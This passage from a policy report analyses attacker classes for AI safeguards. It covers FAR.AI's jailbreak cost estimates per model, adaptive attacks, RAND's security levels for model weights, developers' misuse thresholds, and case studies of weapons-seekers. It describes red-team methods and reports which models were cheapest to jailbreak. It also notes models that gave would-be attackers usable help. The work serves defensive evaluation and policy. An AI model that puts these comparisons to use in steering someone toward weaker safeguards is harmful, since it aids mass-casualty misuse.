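|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

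When no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite cost, which claims too much after a limited search. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound with a statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three. Suppose a share *p* of all possible candidates works. The chance that *n* random candidates all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work. An attacker who draws from the same pool would then have to try at least 1,000 / 3, or about 333, candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues put the cost of such a search at $14,200.

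The bound applies to the average cost, so an attacker could still succeed with the first candidate. It also depends on how long the testers searched, so a search ten times as long that also found nothing would raise it about tenfold without any change in the safeguards. All twelve entries without a jailbreak have the same value, so the bound cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

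The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact dollar costs. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the short test, the 75% threshold and other assumptions, the costs changed, sometimes severalfold, but the ranking stayed the same.

### Attackers who adapt

The testers fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance. They excluded adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against such systems.

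This limits the result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are good evidence that a person who tries known methods one after another will probably fail, but poor evidence about a specialist who studies each refusal and revises the attack. Even the expert-guided attacks don't test this, because the red teamer chose them beforehand from experience and did not tune them to any particular model. By the smartcard definitions, that approach is closer to a proficient attacker's than to an expert's.

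The two kinds of test gave very different results on GPT-5.5. AISI's experts broke its cyber safeguards in six hours, while FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any domain. The experts could adjust to what they saw, which would explain the difference. But FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to AISI's findings, so those changes may explain it equally well. A fair comparison would need both kinds of test on the same version.

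### A minimum for every developer

Timm and colleagues use the same set of attacks to define the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They think it is hard to define how strong safeguards should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They find a minimum much easier to justify, because a developer can at least adopt the publicly described defences that several competitors already use.

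A model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but one that passes may still be insecure, because the standard does not cover adaptive attacks, other kinds of harm or dangers that do not come from misuse. Like ISASecure's case for level 2 as a minimum for industrial components, the standard is based on what any supplier can reasonably be expected to do.

The standard is based on an attacker with public methods, an automated way of trying them and a modest budget. Timm and colleagues do not specify the attacker's skill or motivation, as IEC 62443 does, so the standard is not a complete design target. It also bases its threshold on current industry practice. That would be a serious flaw in a standard for adequate protection, but it matters less for a minimum standard, provided that nobody advertises a pass as proof of safety. FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks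 and defences improve.

Strengthening safeguards may take longer than adding one more filter. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement, starting with the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in May and July 2025. Progress can also be limited to one domain. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5.

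### Average success rates and the Resilience Gap

Many benchmarks report only the average share of attacks that succeed. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, present one from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They put 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons, to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks and compared the answers. The Resilience Gap is the difference:

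Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Across all eight models, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increase was largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Every attack was a single message using a known method, so the benchmark represents a layman who copies a prompt, sends it once and gives up if it fails.

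The gap varied widely between models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models but negative for three of the five larger ones, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have reacted to signs of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful content. They add that the model that judged the answers may also have made mistakes.

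A model can have a small gap because it already answers most harmful requests, so attacks can do little to make it less safe. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero but is useless. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the gap together with the model's ordinary safety and its capability.

Even a correct average success rate is a poor measure of effort, because an attacker won't keep choosing methods at random. Suppose testers try ten methods on a hundred requests and one attempt in ten succeeds. If every method has a 10% chance on every request, an attacker who needs 20 answers has to make about 200 attempts.

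Alternatively, nine of the methods might never work while the tenth always does. The attacker then finds the working method after five or six attempts on average and gets all 20 answers in about 25. The average success rate is 10% in both cases, but the second safeguard takes about one-eighth as many attempts to defeat. The successes could also all fall on the same ten requests, in which case repeating these methods would never produce an answer to the other ninety.

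The same problem affects developers' figures. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through on those tests fell from 41% to 8.5%. In Astra's system card, OpenAI adds that internal and external red teaming, including automated attacks, found the model significantly more robust.

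Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which let 41% through, is one of the models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's percentages seem to measure the model's own refusals, while a customer also has to get past the classifiers around it. OpenAI and FAR.AI also used different attacks. To turn either percentage into an estimate of effort, OpenAI would have to report how many attempts an attacker needs for each answer, how long an attempt takes and how soon the account is closed.

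### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way. AISI also found differences between providers, with basic, widely available jailbreaks working on some recent models and specialists needing many hours to jailbreak others.

The attacker's cost is therefore that of the suitable model that is cheapest to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's random search, a chemical jailbreak costs $102 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. If both models could give the help the attacker wants, Anthropic's stronger safeguards would protect its own model but leave the attacker's cost at $102. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so switching models would give this attacker no obvious advantage. Attackers could also use open-weight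 models, whose safeguards users can remove.

A public ranking might help attackers choose a target. Timm and colleagues withheld the details of successful jailbreaks and sent the full results to the companies before publication. The ranking probably reveals little to attackers with a similar toolkit, who could learn the same thing for a few hundred dollars. It is more useful to people who have no toolkit and would otherwise have started with a model that is harder to break. It also puts pressure on the companies ranked lowest.

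Strong safeguards on a single model can still be worthwhile if that model is clearly more capable than the others. AISI argues that they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. The delay lasts only until a poorly protected model becomes equally capable.

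## Attacker classes in RAND's security levels and developers' misuse thresholds

An attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards may try to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, with no classifiers, monitoring or account bans. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, published a scheme for protecting weights that grades security by the type of attacker it should stop, much as the IEC 62443 security levels do for industrial plants. The scheme doesn't cover misuse through a model's ordinary interface, so it doesn't grade safeguards against jailbreaks, but developers cite it in policies that cover both theft and misuse.

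### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The table condenses their definitions, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in full.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited professional expertise in information security | several days | up to $1,000 | none | hobbyist hackers |
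| OC2 | one person with broad ability in information security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the company | many professional hackers who work alone |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
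| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades | the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

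RAND specifies attackers' time and budget, which IEC 62443 does not, so two companies that plan for OC3 have roughly the same opponent in mind. Each description is an upper limit, so a team of four with $100,000 exceeds OC2 and belongs in OC3, although it is much weaker than the OC3 limit of ten professionals with $1 million. The budget limit rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4.

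The classes describe operations, and one organisation can mount operations of several classes. When a capable hacker group works through a list of random targets, each operation counts as OC2. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The class of operation a company faces therefore depends partly on how much an attacker wants its weights. IEC 62443 lists motivation as a separate attribute, whereas RAND treats it as part of the effort an attacker is prepared to make.

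RAND puts disgruntled employees, who fit none of the IEC 62443 levels, in OC3 with criminal groups, because robust protection against either costs about the same. The measures needed against each overlap only partly, so a company that wants protection against OC3 has to implement both sets.

RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by combining attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, on which each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. It describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum and advises companies to adjust their defences if the attackers they expect don't match a class. A single scale may fit people who seek weapons less well than it fits hackers.

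### From attacks to controls

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their estimates to score how feasible each vector is for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

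A score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available security. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if further steps remain. The score is for the most capable attacker in the class.

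The score for one operation understates the risk to a company that faces many. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

RAND uses the scores to assign controls to its five security levels, RAND SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. The measures against a vector go into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that vector. For example, if the scores for recording a computer's electromagnetic emissions from the street were 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4, shielding against it would start at RAND SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

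| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | amateurs (OC1) | multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| RAND SL2 | most professional opportunists (OC2) | weights only on servers, guarded data centres, external security reviews |
| RAND SL3 | criminal syndicates or insiders (OC3) | software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme |
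| RAND SL4 | most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave, a ban on devices near the weights |
| RAND SL5 | most top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence is hard to achieve, because an attacker who has corrupted the right employee may get through several layers at once.

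The rule makes a control's placement sensitive to small differences of opinion. The scores are rough, rounded averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. If a few more experts thought that a criminal group could record the emissions, OC3's score might round to 2 and the shielding would move down to RAND SL3. The scores also assume a victim at SL1, so they don't show whether an attack would still work against a company that already has the SL3 controls. RAND tried to correct for such effects by revising the levels with the experts, without a strict formula.

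Still, RAND's reasoning is easier to check than the choice of functions in IEC 62443, because a critic can dispute the score that put a control in a level. RAND's measures also include testing, which at SL3 should be done by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and code. But RAND describes the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

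The same level number can mean very different things in RAND's scheme and in IEC 62443. RAND expects multifactor authentication from SL1, while IEC 62443 expects it from SL3. At SL2, RAND also asks for physical security keys for sensitive work with model weights. A second factor is much cheaper to add to modern office software than to old industrial equipment.

### Less agreement about stronger attackers

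The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about what OC4 and OC5 can do. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed over attack methods that researchers rarely study or few attackers use, such as side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from a machine's power use, emissions or timing).

Their views of the levels diverged in the same way. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 slightly stricter, and others wanted it slightly looser or different in a few details. They disagreed about what is possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

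One cause is a lack of evidence. Most sophisticated state operations go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of those they knew of had never become public. An analysis of publicly known attacks would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. Prices don't help much either. An analyst might estimate that a working attack on a popular web browser costs $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. Smartcard evaluators account for the same difference by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it.

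RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" to achieve. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would need new hardware for running models without exposing their weights, and probably help from national security agencies. RAND accordingly defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, while an SL5 system need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to do so.

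### From weights to algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND also applied the five classes to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. They defined insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, each of which addresses the OC of the same number.

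Weights and insights face the same attackers, but insights are harder to protect. Weights fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers, whereas a researcher may let an insight slip in a few sentences at a party. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, social engineering and information from former employees, because these depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

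This suggests that attacker classes can be reused for a new problem if somebody works out the attacks and controls for that problem. Misuse safeguards would need the same work. OC1 and OC2 attackers start with no access to the company, whereas a person who wants to jailbreak a public chatbot can open an account. RAND's classes also grade skill in information security, and an excellent hacker may have no skill at evading safeguards.

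The jailbreak times and costs that AISI and FAR.AI measured mostly fit within RAND's limits for OC1, but both sets of jailbreaks depended on specialists, so they don't show that an OC1 attacker could have done the same. RAND's figures for time and money would be fairly easy to apply to misuse, but its descriptions of skill would not.

RAND's scale has become a common way to describe AI security. An SL5 Task Force with about 40 members from across the industry wants to make SL5 possible for US companies within three years, according to its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*. Companies don't publish their levels, but she estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. Anthropic has since set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and delayed pre-training of its next model from November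 to January to strengthen its protections, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### The actors that developers name

AI developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Many of these thresholds mention a type of person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects twelve developers' wording as of 21 April 2026. For Anthropic, the table uses the later version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

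| Policy | Actors named for chemical and biological weapons | Actors named for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; a well-resourced team | none |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | novices with a basic relevant technical background; an expert; non-state actors; terrorists | "unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
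| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, April 2026 | small cells of low or moderate skill; a well-resourced group of highly skilled actors | none, but the policy mentions work that takes expert teams a month or more |

The companies broadly agree that the weakest actor of concern is someone with some technical training who lacks the specialist knowledge to make a weapon. Their descriptions of stronger actors are hard to compare because one policy refers to skill, another to resources and a third to both. Zhang asks what distinguishes medium skill from low skill and what it takes to be "well-resourced", and most of the policies don't specify either.

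Smaller developers are sometimes more exact. Magic, which builds coding models, described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. This covers skill, time and money, as an OC does. Microsoft equates an expert with someone who has a doctorate in a related field. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia name no actors. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

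Test results are hard to interpret when the attacker is only vaguely described. A model that produces a working answer once in a hundred attempts would help a patient, well-funded attacker, but probably not one who gives up after five. Zhang therefore argues that developers should describe the attacker before they run the evaluation, and proposes six attributes for this description.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

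Anthropic has redefined its strongest actor more than once in 2026. Zhang reports that in February it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By April, version 3.1 of the policy gave moderately resourced teams with expert support, which need not belong to a state, as its example of who might use AI to develop novel weapons.

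Version 3.4 has two thresholds for these weapons, which Anthropic labels CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team would be able to design and use such a weapon with the model, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

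Anthropic explains in notes that "well-resourced" could mean a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. That budget is near the boundary between RAND's OC3 and OC4 attacker classes. The weapons in question could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

It is hard to say whether the July wording is stricter. A better-resourced team needs less help to finish a weapon, so a model might reach the threshold sooner. But the model now has to replace a world-leading specialist, which is more than giving a team substantial help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Models that Anthropic assessed before and after the change may therefore have faced different tests under a similar name.

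For CB-2, Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, which is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release therefore can't make a model look less dangerous, though it can make a jailbreak look less dangerous on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

The required protection has become less specific over the same period. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a deployment standard and a security standard for ASL-3, one of the AI Safety Levels that prescribed safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Since February 2026, the policy has instead called for a strong argument that the risk is low, because Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail what future models will need. Anthropic still commits to at least the ASL-3 protections at both thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by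 the AI governance institute GovAI. Those protections include classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it commits to itself. At CB-2, it thinks a developer should show that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Its own plan at that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, with no mention of such attackers. Anthropic may do more than this minimum. It explains such gaps by arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if competitors with weaker protections carry on.

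In February 2026, Anthropic set a separate goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined results of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. It hoped this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams that work full time on getting past its safeguards. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with its bounties on biological weapons classifiers. Comparing a system with bounty hunters is a useful test that can be repeated as the safeguards change, but it is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a state-sponsored team, which can keep its methods secret and work for years.

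### The people helped and the people to stop

A capability threshold names the people a model would help. A security level names the people the protection must stop. Policies often put both in the same table, and readers can easily take them for one attacker, since a single threshold can trigger safeguards against misuse and against theft, as Anthropic explains. The July policy shows how far apart they can be:

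| Threshold | Who would be helped | Who must be stopped, in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | people with basic technical backgrounds | individual users and fairly small teams; opportunistic thieves of the weights |
| CB-2 | a well-resourced team without a leading specialist | well-resourced and well-staffed attackers; security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
| Automated research | nobody in particular, since the threshold depends on how much research the model can do | any users, including those with the backing of leading states; employees up to the chief executive |

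At CB-1, the person who needs the model's help may be unable to break any safeguard but can still copy an expert's published jailbreak. A developer that tests its safeguards only against novices would not learn of that jailbreak until it was published. An intelligence agency, by contrast, might break a safeguard easily but gain little from help with known agents if its government already has a chemical weapons programme.

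In its framework, Google DeepMind justifies a lighter requirement for protection against theft by arguing that the actors with low to medium resources whom a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3. This is plausible if the thief and the weapon maker are the same actor, because a poorly funded group that wants a pathogen will rarely be able to break into a leading AI company.

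The thief and the person who misuses the model need not be the same, however. A criminal gang could steal the weights for ransom and publish them when the company refuses to pay, or a disgruntled employee could leak them. A weak group would then have the model without having to steal it. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Google DeepMind's argument therefore also has to assume that stronger thieves would keep the weights to themselves, which seems reasonable for a state but much less so for an extortionist.

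Who counts as an attacker can also depend on political agreements. At CB-2, Anthropic bases the required security on the strongest plausible actors not bound by a credible governance regime. For the automated research threshold, it adds that developers and states within such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A treaty could therefore lower the required security even if attackers' capabilities stayed the same.

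The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act, separates theft from misuse more clearly. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to set a security goal that specifies which threat actors their security measures should protect against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The goal covers theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. For misuse, the code requires safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but developers don't have to specify which attackers those measures should withstand. A company can therefore comply by naming criminal syndicates as the attackers its servers must withstand, without saying whether its chatbot should withstand a novice or an expert.

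## Whether people who seek weapons fit a single scale of attackers

When safeguards hold against the third class on a five-step scale, their developer would like to conclude that they also hold against the two classes below. One test would then cover a great many people, which is the main attraction of a single scale. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Skill, resources and motivation rise together, so one number can stand for all of them.
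2. Evasion skill goes with weapons skill, so the people who can get past a safeguard are also the people who could use the help behind it.
3. A safeguard that stops a strong attacker stops every weaker one.
4. Attackers work alone and do not borrow methods, so nobody attacks with more skill than their own.

IEC 62443 defines its levels so that the attacker's attributes rise together, and RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification. Few people have seriously tried to make weapons of mass destruction, but the known cases are varied enough to test the premises of a single scale.

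### Skill, resources and motivation

Attacker attributes such as motivation, resources and skill tend to rise together. Organisations that badly want something raise money for it and use the money to hire skilled people. An intelligence agency has more of these attributes than a criminal gang, which usually has more than a hobbyist.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to hasten the apocalypse, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult by then had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled some two dozen properties. Zhang puts the cost of its sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 prices. An attacker with that much money and determination belongs at SL 4 on the IEC 62443 scale.

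Aum Shinrikyo was less skilled at making biological weapons than chemical ones, and its attempts at biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. The man in charge of that programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. Bleek draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, from the research for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the two programmes in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas trained people can follow a recipe in chemistry. A single score for the cult's skill would be wrong for at least one of the programmes.

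The 2001 anthrax letters suggest the opposite combination. The letters, sent to US news organisations and senators, killed five people. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Some of his colleagues rejected the attribution, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had expert skill, a government scientist's salary and no helpers. His job also gave him access to a laboratory that an outsider would have had to build, and the IEC 62443 definitions have no attribute for that kind of access.

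States do not always have the skills to match their budgets either. Libya worked on nuclear weapons on and off for about three decades before giving up in December 2003. It had oil revenue and bought equipment and design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but Libyan officials told international inspectors that they had nobody competent to evaluate the documents.

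At the other end of the scale, a teenager acting alone killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for advice on firearms over about eight months. Her hobbyist skills and equipment fit SL 2, but her motivation was higher than SL 2 assumes.

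The next table places the four actors, with the IEC phrase "specific to control systems" changed to "specific to the weapon". It omits the attackers' means, which depend largely on what they can buy and what they know how to build.

| Actor | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Where the level misfits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological programme | extended (SL 4) | relevant training, little practice (between SL 2 and SL 3) | high (SL 4) | skills too low for SL 4 |
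| Sender of the 2001 letters, on the FBI's account | low (SL 2) | specific to the weapon (SL 3 or SL 4) | disputed | resources too low for SL 3; no attribute for access |
| Libya's nuclear programme | extended (SL 4) | generic (SL 2) | moderate (SL 3), since the effort came and went | skills too low for SL 3 or SL 4 |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker | low (SL 2) | generic (SL 2) | high (SL 4) | motivation too high for SL 2 |

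An assessor could still force each of them onto the scale. If the assessor goes by each one's highest attribute, Aum, Libya and the teenager are all SL 4, and the sender of the letters is SL 3 or above. If the assessor goes by the lowest, Libya, the teenager and the sender of the letters are SL 2, with Aum just above them. Either rule puts a government and a lone teenager in the same class.

No classification fits everyone, and four notorious cases don't show how common it is for attackers not to fit the scale, since historians and journalists are drawn to unusual attackers. But the attackers who don't fit include people AI developers worry about. A model supplies knowledge, so it could be most useful to a group that has money and determination but lacks skill, as Aum's biological programme did. The IEC 62443 table has no row for such a group.

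### Evasion skill and weapons skill

An engineer who understands a factory's controllers can use that knowledge both to break in and to do damage. An AI safeguard only controls access to the AI's help, so an attacker who gets past it still has to do the harmful work away from the keyboard, with different skills.

Skill at making weapons and skill at getting past AI safeguards probably overlap somewhat. Educated people may be better at both, and a specialist's questions look more like ordinary research. A developer might therefore assume that the same people are "novices" or "experts" at both.

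Anthropic rejects that assumption in its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores the two separately. It is also easy to think of people with only one of the skills:

| | Little weapons skill | Much weapons skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little evasion skill** | the Tumbler Ridge attacker, as far as published reports show | a microbiologist who has never tried a jailbreak |
| **Much evasion skill** | a hobbyist who breaks chatbots for fun | a state programme that employs both kinds of specialist |

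People in the top row may not need evasion skill. OpenAI closed one of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's accounts in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. She also used a second account, which takes no technical skill, and the company says it found that account only after the attack.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with online platforms against terrorist content, tested 27 leading models with simple, single questions. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. Going by these results, a safeguard can fail against someone with no skill at evading it, whatever their skill with weapons.

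How the two skills go together also affects how many people are dangerous. Take an invented population in which one would-be attacker in a hundred can break a certain safeguard and one in a hundred could use the answers. If they are the same people, one in a hundred is dangerous. If the two skills are unrelated, the share is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Treating the two skills as one therefore looks cautious, but the separation between them protects the public only while attackers have to evade the safeguards themselves. Once a working jailbreak circulates, everyone who could use the answers can also get them, and the share returns to one in a hundred.

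Sceptics can reply that evading safeguards matters little if the people who manage it can't use what they get. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, says in Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* that a biological or chemical attack would still require prior expertise, skills and access to laboratories or equipment. If he is right, a hobbyist who jailbreaks chatbots for fun is a minor danger compared with a microbiologist. Developers are also most likely to miss the microbiologist if they use "novice" to describe both jailbreaking skill and scientific skill. A test in which beginners write their own jailbreaks and then try to use the answers doesn't cover a scientist who copies a jailbreak prompt or a beginner who gets help from a scientist.

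The attacker's evasion skill determines how hard testers should try to break the safeguard, and their weapons skill determines which answers count as dangerous. An incomplete answer may be useless to a beginner but give a specialist exactly the information they lacked.

### When stopping a strong attacker covers a weaker one

If attackers differ in only one ability, a safeguard that stops a stronger attacker will also stop a weaker one. FAR.AI's tests give some evidence that this holds for evasion skill, since the expert mostly broke the same weak points as the random search, only more often.

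The premise can be proved for attackers who differ in several abilities, but only under a condition. Write an attacker's abilities as a list of numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), with one entry each for money, evasion skill, patience and so on. A safeguard sets a minimum for each, *d* = (*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), and the attacker gets through only if

*x*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ for every *i*

Suppose a second attacker, *y*, has at least as much of everything as *x*. If the safeguard stops *y*, then *y* falls short of at least one minimum, so *y*ᵢ < *d*ᵢ for some *i*. Because *x*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ, *x* falls short of the same minimum, and the safeguard stops *x* too.

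The proof fails if *x* has more of anything than *y*. If *y* is richer but *x* is more skilled, the safeguard may have stopped *y* because *y* lacked skill, so we can't infer whether it will stop *x*.

A developer might give detailed help with biology only to people who prove that they work at a recognised laboratory. Aum might well have stayed away despite its money. According to Bleek, the cult avoided ordinary suppliers of biological material, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. The scientist whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters would have passed the check with his work email address. The check could therefore stop an attacker with more resources and admit one with fewer.

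The inequality leaves out that having more of an attribute can also make an attacker easier to catch. In 1990 the Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for buying land fraudulently. According to one senior member, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. A person working alone at home has no land deals for the police to investigate. Similarly, a developer that looks for groups of accounts working together should find a team of fifty sooner than one patient user.

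Safeguards that threaten consequences, such as tracing a user and informing the police, do little against people who expect to die. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, as did a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He, too, had used ChatGPT in his planning, officials said in NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). The same threats might have deterred a cautious criminal with far more money and skill.

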